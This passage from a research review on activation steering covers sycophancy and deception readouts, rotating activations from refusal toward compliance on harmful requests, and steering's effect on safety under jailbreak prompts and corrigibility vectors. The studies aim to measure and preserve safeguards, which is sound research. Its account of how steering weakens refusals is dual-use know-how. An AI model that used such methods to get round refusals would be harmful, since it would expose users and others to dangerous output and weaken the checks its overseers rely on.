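Some studies measure steering by its effect on the model's answers to a fixed question, because this takes less compute than generating and rating full responses. Bajwa and Poesio measured both answers and full responses. For the answers, they steered only the tokens of a transcript, asked the model whether the behavior was present, and subtracted the probability of "NO" from that of "YES". For the full responses, they steered the model as it wrote its own and had a judge model rate the result from 1 to 10.

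The readout often moved when behavior didn't. One sycophancy direction came from a probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily. On the arithmetic questions, increasing its steering strength from −2 to 2 raised the readout steadily from −1.28 to 0.77, in units of the normal gap between candid and sycophantic transcripts, but judged sycophancy stayed flat. Steering with the difference in means at a strength of 1 lowered the readout to −0.92, while judged sycophancy reached its maximum.

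Steering gave more encouraging results for high-stakes situations, where a model's actions could have serious consequences. On new examples like those used in training, steering with the difference in means raised the judged rating from 2.46 at a strength of −2 to 4.08 without steering and 7.54 at a strength of 2. On real conversations from another dataset, a strength of 2 raised the readout by 1.34, but the judged rating rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. A direction that changes behavior on examples like its training data can apparently have little effect on behavior elsewhere.

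The flat results may partly reflect noise or errors by the judge, whose ratings Bajwa and Poesio did not check against people's. The readout also rose in both directions in a role-playing test of deception, by 0.35 at a strength of 2 and by 0.12 at −2, so large changes in either direction may affect the answer for reasons unrelated to deception.

An equivalent readout for assistance could be made by steering the model while it reads a partial answer and asking whether the answer gives the user everything they asked for. A steady rise in "yes" responses as steering gets stronger would show that the direction affects how the model judges assistance. Testing whether the model also gives more assistance would require rating the responses it writes under steering.

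For high-stakes situations, detection worked best at layer 20, while steering, as measured by the readout, worked best with the group of layers from 6 to 10. A researcher who steers only at the layer that best predicts assistance could therefore miss an effect at other layers.

### Rotating from refusal to compliance

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, come closest to showing what happens between refusal and compliance. Instead of adding a vector, they rotate activations within a plane. One axis, $b_1$, is a refusal direction from harmful and harmless prompts. The other, $b_2$, is at right angles to it and captures how the refusal direction varies between layers. If $x_P$ is the part of an activation that lies in the plane, rotating it to the angle $\theta$ gives

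$$x' = x - x_P + \lVert x_P\rVert\,(\cos\theta\; b_1 + \sin\theta\; b_2)$$

At 0°, the rotated part of the activation points along the refusal direction, and at 180° it points the opposite way. Rotation doesn't change its length, which avoids the very large activations that strong steering can produce. In the main tests, Vu and Nguyen rotated only activations with a positive projection onto the refusal direction.

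They tested six models on 104 harmful requests in steps of 10°. A judge model sorted the responses into refusals, redirections with no harmful content, indirect answers that begin reluctantly and then comply, and direct answers. In five of the models, refusals dominated on one side of the circle. As the angle moved away from that side, redirections became more common, followed by indirect or direct answers. Rotation in a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models, so the choice of plane matters.

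One printed example allows a rough check of whether position along the refusal direction determines the type of response. The model refused at 20°, redirected at 300°, answered indirectly at 100° and answered directly at 200°. The cosines of these angles, which give the positions along $b_1$, are 0.94, 0.50, −0.17 and −0.94. The responses move from refusal to compliance as the cosine falls, but they don't follow the order of the angles.

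A single request is very weak evidence that steering changes assistance by degrees, and the four classes don't measure how much of the requested content a response supplies. An indirect answer can contain as much of it as a direct one. The shares of each class could also change because individual requests switch abruptly between classes at different angles. Rating assistance at all 36 angles, including for harmless requests, would do much to settle the question.

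The rotation preserved most models' scores on general benchmarks, but a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model did worse between 160° and 280°. When Vu and Nguyen rotated every activation instead of a selected group, the two smallest models often wrote incoherent text, sometimes with refusal phrases in other languages. They measured this incoherence partly by the text's perplexity under the unsteered model. Perplexity can't replace ratings of coherence, because repetitive text can also have low perplexity.

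### Transfer to new tasks and combined vectors

A scale should mean roughly the same thing for different kinds of request. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested a similar question for 36 style preferences, such as a formal tone, rhymes or bullet points. They chose a layer and strength for each vector using short general questions, then steered two models on writing summaries and emails.

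Many traits became weaker on the new tasks, more often in summaries than in emails. Second-person narration and headers transferred poorly in both models, while the style of a tweet became stronger in both. Subbiah and colleagues changed the judge and the rating scale between settings, so part of the difference may come from the scoring. A study of assistance should use the same judge and rating scale throughout and report the change in rating per unit of steering strength for each task. If a strength of 1 adds a full level on medical questions and almost nothing on programming questions, a single strength scale for both would be misleading.

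Steering with two vectors at once lowered average trait scores by 16 to 40 points out of 100 compared with steering for each trait alone, depending on the model and method. With four vectors, most methods no longer produced the traits. Scaling the vectors to the same norm before averaging them kept the text more coherent but often weakened the traits. Researchers who subtract vectors for danger or length from a direction for assistance therefore need to repeat the experiment with the combination they intend to use.

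### Effects on safety

Steering is often meant to reduce over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests that look dangerous. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested whether steering can do this while the model still refuses harmful requests as before. They applied five steering methods, in versions designed to preserve correct refusals, to four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

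On new requests like those in training, compliance with harmless but suspicious-looking requests rose by 4 to 32 percentage points. The share of safe responses to plainly harmful requests changed by −10 to +5 points, and most changes were not statistically significant. But when the harmful requests came with jailbreak prompts, this share fell by 5 to 30 points, and a test on plainly harmful requests alone would have missed most of that drop. Goyal and Daumé found that the activations for requests with jailbreak prompts were closer to those for harmless requests, so steering toward compliance could affect both.

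Steering with vectors for unrelated behaviors can also weaken safety. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) steered three models for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. Steering raised the models' average rate of unsafe responses in adversarial and ordinary safety tests from about 12% to 25%. Removing the standard refusal direction from the vectors lowered the rate only to 21%.

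Li and Kasneci therefore used training to find a better direction to remove. The training favors directions whose removal restores refusals of harmful requests, while limiting changes in the intended steering effect and any increase in false refusals. With the corrected vectors, the average rate of unsafe responses was 8.5%, below the rate without steering. The corrected vectors had 88% to 113% of the original steering effect, depending on the model. False refusals barely changed on ordinary instructions. On harmless questions with alarming words, they were at most 3.2 percentage points more common than without steering.

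Both limits on the training mattered. In a test with one model and one behavior, dropping them raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests by about 50 percentage points. The results also show why researchers should steer in both directions. The two Qwen models became less safe mainly at positive strengths, but Llama gave unsafe responses more often at both positive and negative strengths.

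The same repair would be harder to apply to a direction that represents assistance. More help with a harmful request often means more harm, so the part of the vector that weakens refusals may also help raise assistance. A researcher could apply the repair and check whether assistance still rises on harmless requests. On risky requests, the goal would be to raise assistance only as far as a safe completion. ALTSTEER's leakage shows why refusal counts aren't enough to test this.

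### Minimum results to report

Before calling a direction a scale of assistance, a paper should report at least these results:

- Average assistance, harm and coherence on held-out requests at five or more strengths, including both signs and zero, with standard errors and the number of missing ratings.
- The share of responses at each level of assistance for every strength, and the share of requests whose rating never falls as the strength rises.
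- The same ratings for random directions of equal length, a direction from shuffled labels, and system prompts written for each level.
- The range of strengths over which coherence stays close to normal, chosen on requests that are not in the final test.
- Agreement between the judge model and people on steered responses, especially those in the middle of the scale.
- Results for each topic and task, with harmless and harmful requests kept apart, and with controls for the wording and length of the steered responses.
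- Changes in false refusals and in the safety of responses to harmful requests, both plain and disguised.
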